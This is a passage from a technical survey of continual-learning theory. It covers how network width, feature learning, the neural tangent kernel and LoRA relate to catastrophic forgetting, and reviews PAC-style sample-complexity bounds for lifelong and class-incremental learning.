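| Rotated MNIST | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 | 65.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 | 75.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | standard | 81.1% | 37.3 | 47.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 8 times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 | 59.7% |

The wider networks also learned new tasks at least as well as the narrower ones, so their lower forgetting was not a result of learning less. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the loss gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, so a step on a new task changes the old loss less.

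Widening a network reduces forgetting only modestly. On Rotated MNIST, a 64-fold increase in width removed 10 of the 37 points of forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, networks usually have a separate head for each task, in which case the kernel theory predicts no forgetting. The widest network still lost 29 points, so it was probably far from the kernel regime.

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) repeats the comparison with longer training. In a two-layer network on Rotated MNIST, forgetting again fell steadily as width increased, and the weights moved less relative to their initial size. The paper also tests WideResNets, convolutional networks with an adjustable number of channels, on three sequences of photographs. In these networks, greater width reduced forgetting only if training stopped after a few epochs. When the networks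 were trained to convergence on each task, the benefit disappeared, and the weights still moved a long way even at widths greater than those used in practice.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the benefit of width under short training mainly to lower accuracy at the start, since a network that never learned a task well has less to forget. This doesn't fit the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks started from higher accuracy and still forgot less. Wenger and colleagues' other explanation, that fully trained networks are outside the kernel regime, has better support. In a WideResNet trained on 400 images, the gradients could change far too much for the network to count as nearly linear. The change exceeded the limit in a standard convergence theorem by many orders of magnitude, and it grew with more data.

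Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, bound how far the outputs on an old task move in a network of finite width $W$. After $s$ further tasks, the expected change is at most about

$$C\,s\,W^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ grows exponentially with depth. They do not prove the dependence on width from first principles. They assume that the relative change in each layer's weights during a task is at most proportional to $W^{-\beta}$, and estimate $\beta$ by experiment. The best fit was 0.31 on Rotated MNIST and 0.12 on a similar benchmark with pictures of clothing. Halving the bound therefore takes a network about 9 times wider in the first case and more than 300 times wider in the second.

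In the kernel regime, $\beta$ would be ½, because the total distance the weights move stays about the same as the network widens, while the largest singular value of a square matrix of standard Gaussian weights grows like $\sqrt W$. The fitted values suggest that ordinary networks become lazy much more slowly as they widen. Guha and Lakshman trained networks with up to 65,536 units per layer and saw the benefit of width level off. Even that width is far below what Taheri and colleagues' guarantee would require for inputs of this size.

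### Lazy and rich training

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, attribute these conflicting results to differences in how much the features change. They divide the network's output by a constant $\gamma$, as in the example with one hidden unit. When a network with $N$ units per layer fits a task, the input to each hidden unit changes by about $\gamma/\sqrt N$. The scaling used in NTK theory, called the NTK parametrization, sets $\gamma=1$, so this change vanishes as the network widens. The alternative, the maximal update parametrization, makes $\gamma$ and the learning rate $\eta$ grow with width:

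$$\gamma=\gamma_0\sqrt{N/64},\qquad \eta=\eta_0\,\gamma_0^2\,N/64 .$$

Each unit's input then changes by an amount that depends on $\gamma_0$ but not on the width. The learning rate must grow because dividing the output by $\gamma$ would otherwise slow training by a factor of $\gamma^2$. Values of $\gamma_0$ near 0 give the lazy regime, while a value of 1 gives the rich regime, in which features change substantially.

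At a width of 64, the two parametrizations agree if $\gamma_0=1$. At width $N$, the NTK parametrization is equivalent to setting $\gamma_0=8/\sqrt N$, which is 0.25 for 1,024 units and 0.125 for 4,096. Widening a network under this parametrization therefore also makes it lazier. According to Graldi and colleagues, the same is true of the default parametrization in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

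The main experiments trained a six-layer residual network on Split-CIFAR10, which has five tasks of two classes each. The network had a separate head for each task and trained for five epochs per task, and the results are averages over five runs. Forgetting fell as the network became wider under the NTK parametrization, but not under the maximal update parametrization with $\gamma_0=1$.

They then varied $\gamma_0$ directly. After training on a task, they recorded the hidden activations for its images and computed how similar the activations for different images were to one another. They measured feature change by how much these similarities shifted during later tasks. Below a threshold of roughly 0.1, there was little feature change or forgetting. Above it, both rose sharply. Extra width reduced forgetting only below the threshold.

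With sequential tasks, the final error was lowest at $\gamma_0\approx0.1$. Raising $\gamma_0$ to this value greatly improved learning and caused little forgetting, but beyond that the extra forgetting outweighed the gain. When the same network trained on all ten classes at once, more feature learning always lowered the error. The best value for sequential tasks was the same at every width, so a practitioner could find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

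Graldi and colleagues measure forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20% and a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%. This keeps networks that learn poorly from getting low forgetting scores merely because they have little accuracy to lose, but it does not subtract the accuracy a network would get by guessing. On a two-class task, a network that falls from 60% to 50% has forgotten everything it learned, but its forgetting score is 17%. Some of the low forgetting at very small $\gamma_0$ may therefore reflect poor learning. This is less of a concern near $\gamma_0 = 0.1$, where the network learned each task well.

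#### Infinitely wide networks can also forget

Infinite width does not by itself make a network lazy. With $\gamma_0$ above zero, features continue to change in the infinite-width limit, and Graldi and colleagues derived equations for this case in a network with one hidden layer. If $\Delta_i$ is the label minus the output on example $i$, the squared loss on task A changes during training on task B at the rate

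$$-\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}\Delta_i\,\Theta_t(x_i,x_j)\,\Delta_j .$$

The lazy theory uses the same equation with a fixed kernel. Here the kernel $\Theta_t$ changes with training time $t$, because the hidden features move at a rate proportional to $\gamma_0$ and to the current errors $\Delta_j$.

Solving these equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so the simulations used only 30 images of digits. The two tasks scrambled the pixels differently. Forgetting again rose steeply with $\gamma_0$, and the average loss was again lowest near $\gamma_0 = 0.1$. Finite networks approached these curves as they got wider.

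These experiments give good evidence that more feature learning causes more forgetting on dissimilar tasks, but weaker evidence for an abrupt change between two regimes. The learning rate grows with $\gamma_0^2$, which Graldi and colleagues suggest may be too fast in the rich regime and may cause some of the sharp rise. In the example with one hidden unit, the drift also looks flat for small values of $\gamma$ and steep for larger ones, even though it grows smoothly, at first in proportion to $\gamma^2$.

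#### Similar tasks favour more feature learning

Graldi and colleagues controlled task similarity in Permuted MNIST by scrambling only part of each image. The more pixels they left in place, the less the features changed at a given $\gamma_0$. Both the threshold and the best setting moved towards 1. (The paper's introduction states this the wrong way round, but its experiments are clear.)

They also divided Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into tasks of different sizes. Five tasks of two classes each gave results like those on Split-CIFAR10. With five tasks of 40 classes each, the best $\gamma_0$ was about 1, and forgetting fell again at the highest levels of feature learning. The features changed during the first task but hardly at all later, which suggests that the first task worked like pretraining and produced features that the other tasks could reuse.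 In this case, wider networks forgot less even with strong feature learning.

These results explain the earlier dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained briefly, so their wide networks stayed relatively lazy, while Wenger and colleagues trained long enough for the features to change. Graldi and colleagues tested this explanation by training for different lengths of time under the NTK parametrization. Longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width.

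The same account may explain why depth did not help. Under both parametrizations, adding layers increases feature learning. When Graldi and colleagues rescaled the layers to cancel this effect, forgetting changed little with depth, though they describe these experiments as preliminary.

### The kernel moves when the task changes

A network can be lazy on its first task and still violate the fixed-kernel assumption on the next. In *Reactivation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet and tracked the NTK on the first task's images before and after a switch to new classes. They made some networks lazy by lowering the learning rate in proportion to width.

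During the first task, wider networks had a more stable kernel, as the theory predicts. When the second task began, the kernel changed rapidly at every width tested, then settled within a few epochs. Its largest eigenvalue dropped sharply and then gradually recovered. Networks with ordinary feature learning showed the same pattern, and it recurred at later task switches.

How much the kernel changed depended on what was new in the second task. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues gave both tasks ten classes and varied how many they shared. The kernel changed more when more classes were new, and the first few new classes had the largest effect. In another set, the second task contained the same classes in different proportions, and the kernel changed far less, with no jump when the task switched. Both sets used only networks with ordinary feature learning.

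The equations of Graldi and colleagues suggest a reason, since in them features change at a rate proportional to the current errors. These errors are small at the end of a task and jump when unfamiliar classes arrive, but not when familiar classes become more or less common.

This is a problem for formulas that use the untrained network's features for every task, because the features change just when the new task begins to affect the old one. The measurements do not show how wrong those formulas are, because Liu and colleagues tracked the kernel between pairs of old images, while forgetting depends on the kernel between old and new images. The results also do not contradict the infinite-width theorems, since every network the researchers tested had finite width.

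### When a network has too few units to keep its features fixed

Shan and colleagues reach some of the kernel theory's results without assuming anything about the path of training. Their model draws the weights at random from a distribution that favours a low training loss, small weights and a small change from the previous task's weights, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of this last preference. If the network must fit the data exactly and $\lambda$ is very large, the weights change only as much as they must to fit the new task. For an infinitely wide network with one head, the results agree with those of the NTK theory, so the kernel predictions for this case do not depend on the details of gradient descent.

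For a single head, the theory also covers long sequences. If all pairs of tasks are related in the same way, the error on the first task after $t$ tasks is approximately

$$F_{\max}\big(1-e^{-(t-1)/\tau}\big).$$

Two task sequences can cause equally little forgetting after one further task but very different amounts by the end. Forgetting levels off quickly when the tasks rely on similar features and builds up for longer when they rely on different ones.

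Shan and colleagues calculated these quantities for permuted and split versions of several image datasets. Their simple formula for two tasks, based on shared features and conflicting rules, closely matched the full theory. Deeper networks forgot less after one further task, but their forgetting accumulated over more tasks, so depth had little effect on the final amount. Mirzadeh and colleagues found no such short-term benefit from depth. This is probably because depth only affects which nearly fixed features an infinitely wide network has, whereas in ordinary networks it also makes the features change more.

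#### Three regimes for separate heads

Separate heads do not interfere with one another in an infinitely wide network. To study smaller networks, Shan and colleagues let the number of examples per task, $P$, grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, $N$. For two tasks, one hidden layer and very large $\lambda$, the outcome depends on the ratio $\alpha=P/N$.

| Examples per hidden unit | First task | Second task |
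|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<1$ | no forgetting | learned with fixed features, but test error grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1 |
| $1<\alpha<\alpha_c$ | no forgetting | training error is zero, but the network fails on new data |
| $\alpha>\alpha_c$ | some forgetting | the network generalises |

Below one example per unit, the new head alone has enough adjustable weights to fit the second task. In the middle regime, the hidden features must change, but they change only in ways that do not affect the first head's output, so forgetting is zero. Continual learning still fails because these changes do not capture the second task's rule, so the new head needs enormous weights to fit the training data.

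The boundary is $\alpha_c=1/\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2$, where $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ measures task similarity and equals 1 for identical tasks. The boundary is about 1.6 examples per unit at a similarity of 0.8, and 4 at a similarity of 0.5. If the similarity is zero or negative, the network never reaches the regime in which it generalises.

In four examples using permuted and split MNIST, the formula placed the boundary at values between 1.5 and 3.2, which matched the abrupt changes in calculated performance. Networks trained by gradient descent showed qualitatively the same pattern. The failure in the middle regime depends on the very strong penalty for changing weights. With a weaker penalty, the network forgot some of the first task but could generalise on both tasks.

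A Split-CIFAR10 task has 10,000 training images, so a network with one hidden layer needs more than 10,000 units to guarantee that it can fit each new task with fixed features. With 4,000 units, the ratio $\alpha$ is 2.5 and the hidden layer has to change, so the kernel theory's prediction of no interference between heads no longer applies.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Pretrained networks already have useful features, so fine-tuning may change those features little. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) uses the drift formula behind the NTK overlap matrix to predict how training on task B will change the outputs on task A. It computes the kernel after training on A rather than before any training, so the formula assumes the kernel stays fixed only while the network learns B. The prediction uses B's examples and labels and requires no training on B.

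The formula is exact when the loss is squared error and the only trainable part is a linear head on a frozen network. Hidekel and Raviv tested the formula by measuring the cosine between the predicted and actual changes in outputs, where 1 means that both changes have the same direction.

| What they trained | Benchmark | 1 minus the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on DINOv2, a vision transformer | Split-CIFAR-100 | below 0.000001 |
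| Linear head on ViT-B/16, another vision transformer | Split-CIFAR-100 | 0.000006 |
| Linear head on ResNet-18 | Split-CIFAR-100 | 0.0064 |
| Small networks, trained from scratch | Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10 | below 0.01 |

The frozen networks were tested on sequences of ten tasks. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the larger error for ResNet-18 to training that had not fully converged. All layers of the small networks were trained, so the formula was only approximate for them. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°, so even a prediction of the right length would be off by about 14% of the size of the change.

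The cosine compares only directions. Hidekel and Raviv also asked whether the overall size of the kernel values between the two tasks' inputs predicts how much the network forgets. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 across pairs of Split-MNIST tasks but only 0.36 for a convolutional network on Split-CIFAR-10. The formula is an approximation when all layers of a large pretrained network change or when training uses small added modules, and they do not report how accurate it is in those cases.

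#### Forgetting along a few directions

On Split-MNIST, most of the forgetting was concentrated in very few directions. Hidekel and Raviv combined the network's outputs on a sample of old images into a vector with 500 entries, and a single direction accounted for 78% of the squared change in that vector. They then kept the same kernel but replaced the new task's residual, which is what the network still has to learn from that task, with a random vector of equal length. The predicted change then spread over more than 100 directions. The concentration therefore depends on the residual as well as the kernel.

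They used this finding to design a penalty on changes along the most important directions, which requires storing some old inputs. With one output layer for all classes, the penalty reduced forgetting on Split-MNIST from 99.6 to 11.3 points, while elastic weight consolidation left it at 99.5. On Split-CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced forgetting only from 85.8 to 51.6 points. The important directions rotated by 34° on average over later tasks on Split-CIFAR-10, compared with 26° on Split-MNIST, so the stored directions went out of date faster.

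Exact prediction is of limited use for a linear head, because the same conditions allow exact joint training from running sums. The formula would be more useful for methods that change the network's features, but its accuracy for those methods is unknown.

#### The angle between tasks in LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large networks. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small update,

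$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank. Because the update is a product of two trained matrices, the network is not linear in its trainable parameters. The kernel formula is a good approximation only if they move little.

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, relates forgetting to $\theta$, the smallest angle between the subspaces that two tasks' loss gradients span. On synthetic tasks, the best fit was

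$$F=1.93\sin^2\theta-0.07,$$

with a correlation of 0.994 between $\sin^2\theta$ and forgetting. According to this formula, perpendicular tasks cause the most forgetting. The kernel theory predicts none at 90°, although forgetting can rise with the angle over part of the range, as in the two-vector example.

Steele's derivation does not resolve the conflict. It starts from a bound whose main term is proportional to $\cos\theta$, which shrinks as the angle grows, and then replaces that term with one that grows. Steele presents the direction of the effect as an empirical finding and suggests that more distinct tasks may be easier to forget.

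The results on real images are inconclusive. For a vision transformer with LoRA on Split-CIFAR100, the correlation between angle and forgetting across pairs of tasks was −0.51, the sign the kernel theory predicts, but an analysis by layer gave +0.53. There were only about eight to ten pairs of tasks, and Steele notes that with eight pairs, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9.

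Steele also compared ordinary LoRA with O-LoRA, which pushes the updates for different tasks to be perpendicular. Forgetting was 13.5 points with LoRA and 12.9 with O-LoRA, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the average angle between tasks was about 60° with both methods, so the comparison does not show whether making tasks more perpendicular would reduce forgetting.

A further claim is that the rank of the update hardly matters when the angle is large. On the synthetic tasks, forgetting was almost identical for ranks from 1 to 32. On Split-CIFAR100, forgetting was 8.6 points at rank 4 and 13.5 at rank 8, so the claim is only roughly true there.

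### Where the kernel account holds

The kernel account is exact for networks of any width when only a linear head is trained, with squared loss, on top of a frozen network. It is also a reasonable approximation when features change little during each task, as in very wide shallow networks or networks with a small $\gamma_0$. Recomputing the kernel after each task lets the account cover more cases, and in small networks this predicted the direction of forgetting well.

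The fixed-kernel assumption fails for ordinary deep networks that train to convergence on dissimilar tasks. The failure is clearest when each task has a separate output head: the theory predicts no forgetting, but real networks can lose tens of percentage points of accuracy. New classes make the assumption less reliable because they cause the features to change again. A stable kernel on the first task is therefore not enough to justify assuming a fixed kernel on the second.

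Width is a poor guide to which case applies, since parametrization, learning rate and training time all affect how far the features move. A better approach is to measure that movement directly by recomputing the kernel on a sample of old and new examples after brief training on the new task. Nobody has yet shown that the kernel accurately predicts forgetting in LoRA or full fine-tuning, so claims about forgetting in the post-training of language models need evidence from those models.

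## Do earlier tasks reduce the data that later tasks need?

The kernel theory describes how gradient descent changes a network's outputs on old tasks. PAC learning is about how many examples a learner needs, without assuming a particular training procedure. If tasks have something in common, a learner that has already solved many of them should need fewer examples for the next, and PAC learning can be used to calculate how many fewer.

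### Learning one task

A PAC learner receives a class of hypotheses and random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a hypothesis with error at most $\epsilon$, whatever the distribution. The sample complexity is the number of examples this requires.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is 1 at or above some threshold $c$ and 0 below it. The learner places its own threshold at the smallest example labelled 1, so it errs only on inputs between $c$ and that example. Its error exceeds $\epsilon$ only if none of the $n$ examples fall in the stretch just above $c$ that holds a share $\epsilon$ of the probability. The chance of this is $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$, so $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ examples are enough to keep it to at most $\delta$. For example, 300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with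 95% confidence.

Richer classes need more examples. The usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. Linear classifiers with $d$ weights have VC dimension $d$. For a class of VC dimension $v$, the sample complexity is about $v/\epsilon$ if some hypothesis fits the task perfectly and about $v/\epsilon^2$ if none does, ignoring constants and logarithms.

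Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (first published in 2000), quotes a standard bound for the general case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the class has an expected error no higher than its training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\Big(v\log\frac{2en}{v}+\log\frac4\delta\Big)} .$$

For thresholds with 10,000 examples, this margin is 0.22, although the direct argument needed only 300 examples for an error of 0.01. The general bound is looser because it must hold for noisy labels and for every class with the same VC dimension. It is more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows than for choosing a sample size.

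### Why the tasks must have something in common

Suppose there are 1,000 threshold tasks and any combination of thresholds is possible. Knowing 999 of the thresholds gives no information about the last, so the learner must learn each task from scratch. If the task number counts as part of the input, the VC dimension of the combined problem is 1,000 times that of one task.

A guarantee that covers all the tasks at once requires more examples per task. To keep the chance of any failure across 1,000 tasks below 5%, each task's chance of failure can be at most 0.005%, which raises the requirement from 300 examples per task to 990. The number of extra examples per task grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

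To show that earlier tasks reduce the data that later tasks need, theorists usually assume that the tasks are drawn at random from a common environment, that they share a small set of features, or both. Baxter introduced the environment, a probability distribution over tasks. The learner receives $n$ examples from each of $m$ random tasks. It then looks through a family of hypothesis classes for one that contains an accurate hypothesis for most tasks in the environment. In character recognition, for example, a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with every character. A learner could learn this step from some characters and use it on others.

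When the tasks share neural-network features, the number of examples needed per task is of order

$$a+\frac bm ,$$

where $a$ is the number needed if the learner already knew the right features and $b$ measures how complex the possible features are. In total, the learner needs about $am+b$ examples, so it pays for the features only once. With $a=50$ and $b=10{,}000$, a single task takes 10,050 examples, while 1,000 tasks take 60 each.

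For the features to suit new tasks too, the learner also needs many training tasks, up to about $b$. More examples per task cannot replace more tasks, because features learned from one character may suit only that character.

The guarantee for new tasks holds on average over the environment, not for every task. The learner also receives all $m$ training tasks at once, so this is not yet continual learning.

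### The expected error on a future task

In *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, Pentina and Lampert (2014) bound the expected error on a future task in terms of the average error on the tasks observed so far. Their predictors pick a hypothesis at random from a probability distribution. The learner starts each task with a prior distribution, and training turns it into a posterior. The bound includes a penalty for how far the posterior has moved from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A prior that already favours good hypotheses keeps this penalty small, so the learner uses earlier tasks to find a better prior.

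Since the learner is uncertain about the best prior, it keeps a distribution over priors, which is $\mathcal P$ before the first task and $\mathcal Q$ after $m$ tasks. With $Q_i$ as the posterior for task $i$, the bound is

$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)+\underbrace{\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{m\sqrt n}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)}_{\text{environment}}+\underbrace{\frac1{m\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\Vert P)}_{\text{individual tasks}}+c .$$

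The left-hand side is the expected error on a new random task after the learner has trained on that task's own sample. $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}$ is the average training error on the observed tasks, and $c$ depends only on $m$, $n$ and $\delta$. If the tasks have different sample sizes, $n$ is the harmonic mean of those sizes. Small samples lower this mean sharply, so for two tasks with 10 and 1,000 examples it is about 20.

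The environment term goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, and the term for individual tasks goes to zero as the number of examples per task grows. A learner with a million examples from each of five tasks can learn those five very well but still be wrong about a sixth.

The learner can compute everything on the right-hand side, so it can choose $\mathcal Q$ by minimising the bound. Pentina and Lampert did this only for linear predictors. They used data on land mines in 29 regions, exam results from 139 schools and 49 tasks of distinguishing collies from other animals. With enough observed tasks, the learned priors gave better predictions on held-out tasks than training on each task separately, and performed about as well as existing transfer methods.

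The numerical guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the land-mine experiment, the learner observed at most 20 regions. With so few regions, the constant $c$ alone adds more than 0.85 to the bound on the loss at 95% confidence. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound was not useful as a guarantee, although it was useful as a training objective. It also covers only future tasks, while later PAC-Bayes bounds cover forgetting of past ones.

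### Tasks that share a few linear features

*Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations* (Cao, Liu and Vempala, 2021) allows tasks to arrive in any order, without assuming a random environment, and its guarantee holds for every task, not just on average. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and task $i$ labels it with the sign of $a_i\cdot x$. The weight vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are unknown but lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, so each is a combination of $k$ shared features.

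The labels have no noise, and the chance that two linear classifiers disagree must be roughly proportional to the angle between their weight vectors. For standard Gaussian inputs, this chance is the angle divided by 180°, so an error of 1% corresponds to an angle of 1.8°.

Separate learning takes about $dm/\epsilon$ examples. With shared features, the total is about

$$\frac{dk^{1.5}+km}{\epsilon} .$$

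The table gives both totals for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor $1/\epsilon$.

| Tasks | Learned separately | With shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 11,230 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 11,680 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 16,180 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 61,180 |

Sharing starts to reduce the total data needed at about 12 tasks. By 1,000 tasks, the total is about 16,000 examples instead of 1,000,000, and each further task adds 5 instead of 1,000.

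#### How the algorithm works

The learner keeps a list of features and does the following for each new task:

1. It fits a combination of the existing features, which takes about $k/\epsilon$ examples.
2. If the error is at most $\epsilon$, it stores the coefficients and moves on.
3. Otherwise, it learns the task from the original $d$ inputs to a smaller error of about $\epsilon/\sqrt k$. This takes about $d\sqrt k/\epsilon$ examples. It then adds the resulting weight vector to the list as a new feature.

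The first step happens for every task, which gives $km/\epsilon$. The last step happens about $k$ times, ignoring logarithms, which gives $k\times d\sqrt k/\epsilon=dk^{1.5}/\epsilon$.

This basic version never changes an old feature or an old task's coefficients, so it does not forget. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it stores about 10,000 numbers, compared with 1,000,000 for separate weight vectors. It needs the task's identity at test time to select the right coefficients.

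If the features were exact, the learner could add at most $k$ of them, since each would supply a new direction in the shared subspace. This count fails when the features are inexact, so Cao and colleagues track the set of directions in the true subspace that the learned features approximate well. Each new feature increases a lower bound on the volume of this set by at least 30%. Since the volume starts small and has an upper limit, the number of new features is at most of order $k\log(\log(k)/\epsilon)$.

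An optional refinement step, which uses no new data, replaces the list with the smallest subspace that passes close to all the learned features. Finding this subspace is NP-hard, but for linear features an efficient approximation needs fewer than $2k$ dimensions. In a simulation with 100 inputs, 5 shared features and 100 tasks, refinement improved both average and worst-task accuracy.

#### How errors in the features add up

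The learner has to learn features more accurately than tasks, because a later task may combine many features. Suppose each of $k$ perpendicular features has an error of size $\alpha$, and all the errors point in the same direction. A task that uses every feature equally gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt k$, so its total error is $k\times\alpha/\sqrt k=\sqrt k\,\alpha$. With 100 features, errors of 0.01 become an error of 0.1. The total stays below $\epsilon$ only if each feature's error is below $\epsilon/\sqrt k$. If the errors pointed in perpendicular directions, the total would be only $\alpha$.

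The earlier *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2014) required a feature error of about $\epsilon^2/k$, which gave a total of $dk^2/\epsilon^2+km/\epsilon$ samples. In the example with $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, at $\epsilon=0.01$, this is fewer than separate learning needs only after about 2,500 tasks.

Cao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their total for learners that use a single-task learner as a black box. Such a learner chooses an accuracy $\epsilon'$, uses about $d/\epsilon'$ examples and receives some weight vector within $\epsilon'$ of the correct one. In the hard case, all the errors point in one direction outside the true subspace. Later tasks are random combinations of the first $k$, and their errors can follow the same pattern. The weight vectors received for these tasks then lie in the subspace the learner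 already has, so learning more tasks does not improve that subspace. The number of tasks in this construction grows exponentially with $k$.

The lower bound does not rule out better methods that combine examples from several tasks. A real learner's errors are unlikely to line up so badly, and combining examples could average them out. With $a$ of order $k$ and $b$ of order $dk$, Baxter's formula gives a total that grows like $dk+km$, without the extra factor of $\sqrt k$. But this result is about the average error over tasks that are all available at once.

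Cao and colleagues tested a related method on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. The method trains a new ResNet-18 for every task, joins the features of all the networks so far and retrains the last layer using 2,000 stored images. Its accuracy averaged 73.8% over the sequence, compared with 69.8% for the next best method. Because the method adds a network without checking whether the old features are good enough, the experiment does not test the theorem. The method also has ten networks after ten tasks, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

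### From linear features to deep networks

The theorem of Cao and colleagues also covers networks with one hidden layer, but Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025) question this part in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*. The result for these networks assumes that two functions with different parameters disagree on many inputs, which can be false.

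Wang and colleagues give a more general result for predictors that apply a simple task-specific layer to a shared representation. The representation can come from any class of functions whose richness is finite in a suitable sense, and the labels may be noisy. For each new task, the learner freezes its current representation and trains only the task-specific layer on a small sample. It keeps that layer if the loss is close enough to the best possible. Otherwise, it draws a larger sample, adds it to a memory buffer and retrains the representation on all the tasks in the buffer together.

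The number of retrainings depends on a quantity called the task-eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which, for each task, some representation fits all the earlier tasks almost perfectly but cannot fit that task, whatever task-specific layer is put on top of it.

With two exact linear features in three-dimensional space, the representation is a plane. One task reveals a direction in the plane, but many planes contain that direction, so the next task can fail the test. Two different tasks determine the plane, so every later task passes. When small errors are allowed, the dimension for $k$ linear features is at most of order $k\log(1/\epsilon)$.

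"Almost perfectly" must mean that the total error on the earlier tasks is small. Wang and colleagues prove that if each earlier task were instead allowed its own error of $\epsilon$, an endless sequence of tasks could make the learner fail again and again, even with linear features.

If $D$ is the task-eluder dimension, the total number of examples is about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big[m\,C_F+D^2\big(C_H+D\,C_F\big)\Big] ,$$

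where $C_F$ and $C_H$ measure the richness of the task-specific layers and the representations. The part with $m$ pays for the small samples and the rest for learning the representation. Only the first part grows with the number of tasks, so the cost of the representation becomes negligible in a long sequence. The buffer also stays bounded, although the guarantee allows it to be large.

For linear features, the total is about $(km+dk^3)/\epsilon^2$. Again ignoring the dependence on $\epsilon$, this is 130,000 in the example with 1,000 tasks, compared with 1,000,000 for separate learning. The saving is smaller than in the bound of Cao and colleagues, but this result holds with noise.

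In return, the learner must know how noisy each task is. If a classifier with frozen features misclassifies 20% of examples, the cause may be inadequate features or noisy labels. Wang and colleagues show that for linear regression, telling these two causes apart can take at least about $\sqrt d$ examples, however few features the tasks share. An upper limit on the noise is enough if the learner accepts an error up to $\epsilon$ above that limit.

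The theorem concerns forward transfer, not forgetting, because its guarantee covers each predictor only at the moment the learner produces it. Retraining the representation can make older predictors less accurate, since they relied on the previous version. The learner would have to store every version of the representation to preserve them.

#### Tests on images

Wang and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 on 50 tasks from CIFAR-10. In each task, the network had to separate one class from five others with an error below 15%. It met this target consistently and trained its representation 8 times on average. On similar MNIST tasks with a 5% target, a smaller network trained its representation 4.9 times on average. In simulations with linear features, the number of representation updates usually matched the number of shared features.

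The small samples for CIFAR-10 had 1,600 images and the large ones had 9,800. The learner therefore drew about 157,000 images on average, not counting validation images, whereas 50 large samples would have taken 490,000. Separate training might have met the target with less than a full sample, so these numbers do not show how much data it would have needed.

The 50 tasks also reuse the same ten classes, so later tasks contain little that is new. Eight large samples total 78,400 images including repeats, more than the 50,000 in the whole training set. The experiment shows that a deep representation can serve many overlapping tasks with few updates, but it doesn't show that a small buffer is enough.

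### When the learner must also recognise the task

All of these methods know which task an input belongs to. In class-incremental learning the model has to work this out. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two factors. If no input belongs to more than one task, the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $j$ of task $t$ is

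$$P(\text{class }j\mid x)=P(\text{class }j\mid\text{task }t,\,x)\times P(\text{task }t\mid x) .$$

If a model assigns 95% probability to the correct class within its task and 80% to the correct task, it assigns 76% to the correct class overall, the product of the two. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, so the total loss is the sum of a loss for the class within the task and a loss for the task. Neither loss can exceed the total, so the total is small if and only if both are small.

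Elastic weight consolidation, which did well on Split MNIST only when the model received the task's identity, falls short on task recognition.

Kim and colleagues also link task recognition to out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A model that recognises tasks well can also detect out-of-distribution inputs for each task. If every task has a good detector, the learner can recognise tasks well by rescaling the detectors' scores to add up to 1.

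The detectors must improve as tasks accumulate. Suppose the correct task's detector gives an input a score of 0.99 and every other detector gives it 0.01. With 10 tasks, the correct task gets a probability of $0.99/(0.99+0.09)$, or 92%. With 100 tasks, it gets only 50%, because the other 99 scores also add up to 0.99.

This analysis describes what a finished model must achieve, not how to train one. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) takes up the question of whether class-incremental learning is possible at all, in the sense that the error approaches the best achievable as the training samples grow. It proves that this is possible under four conditions:

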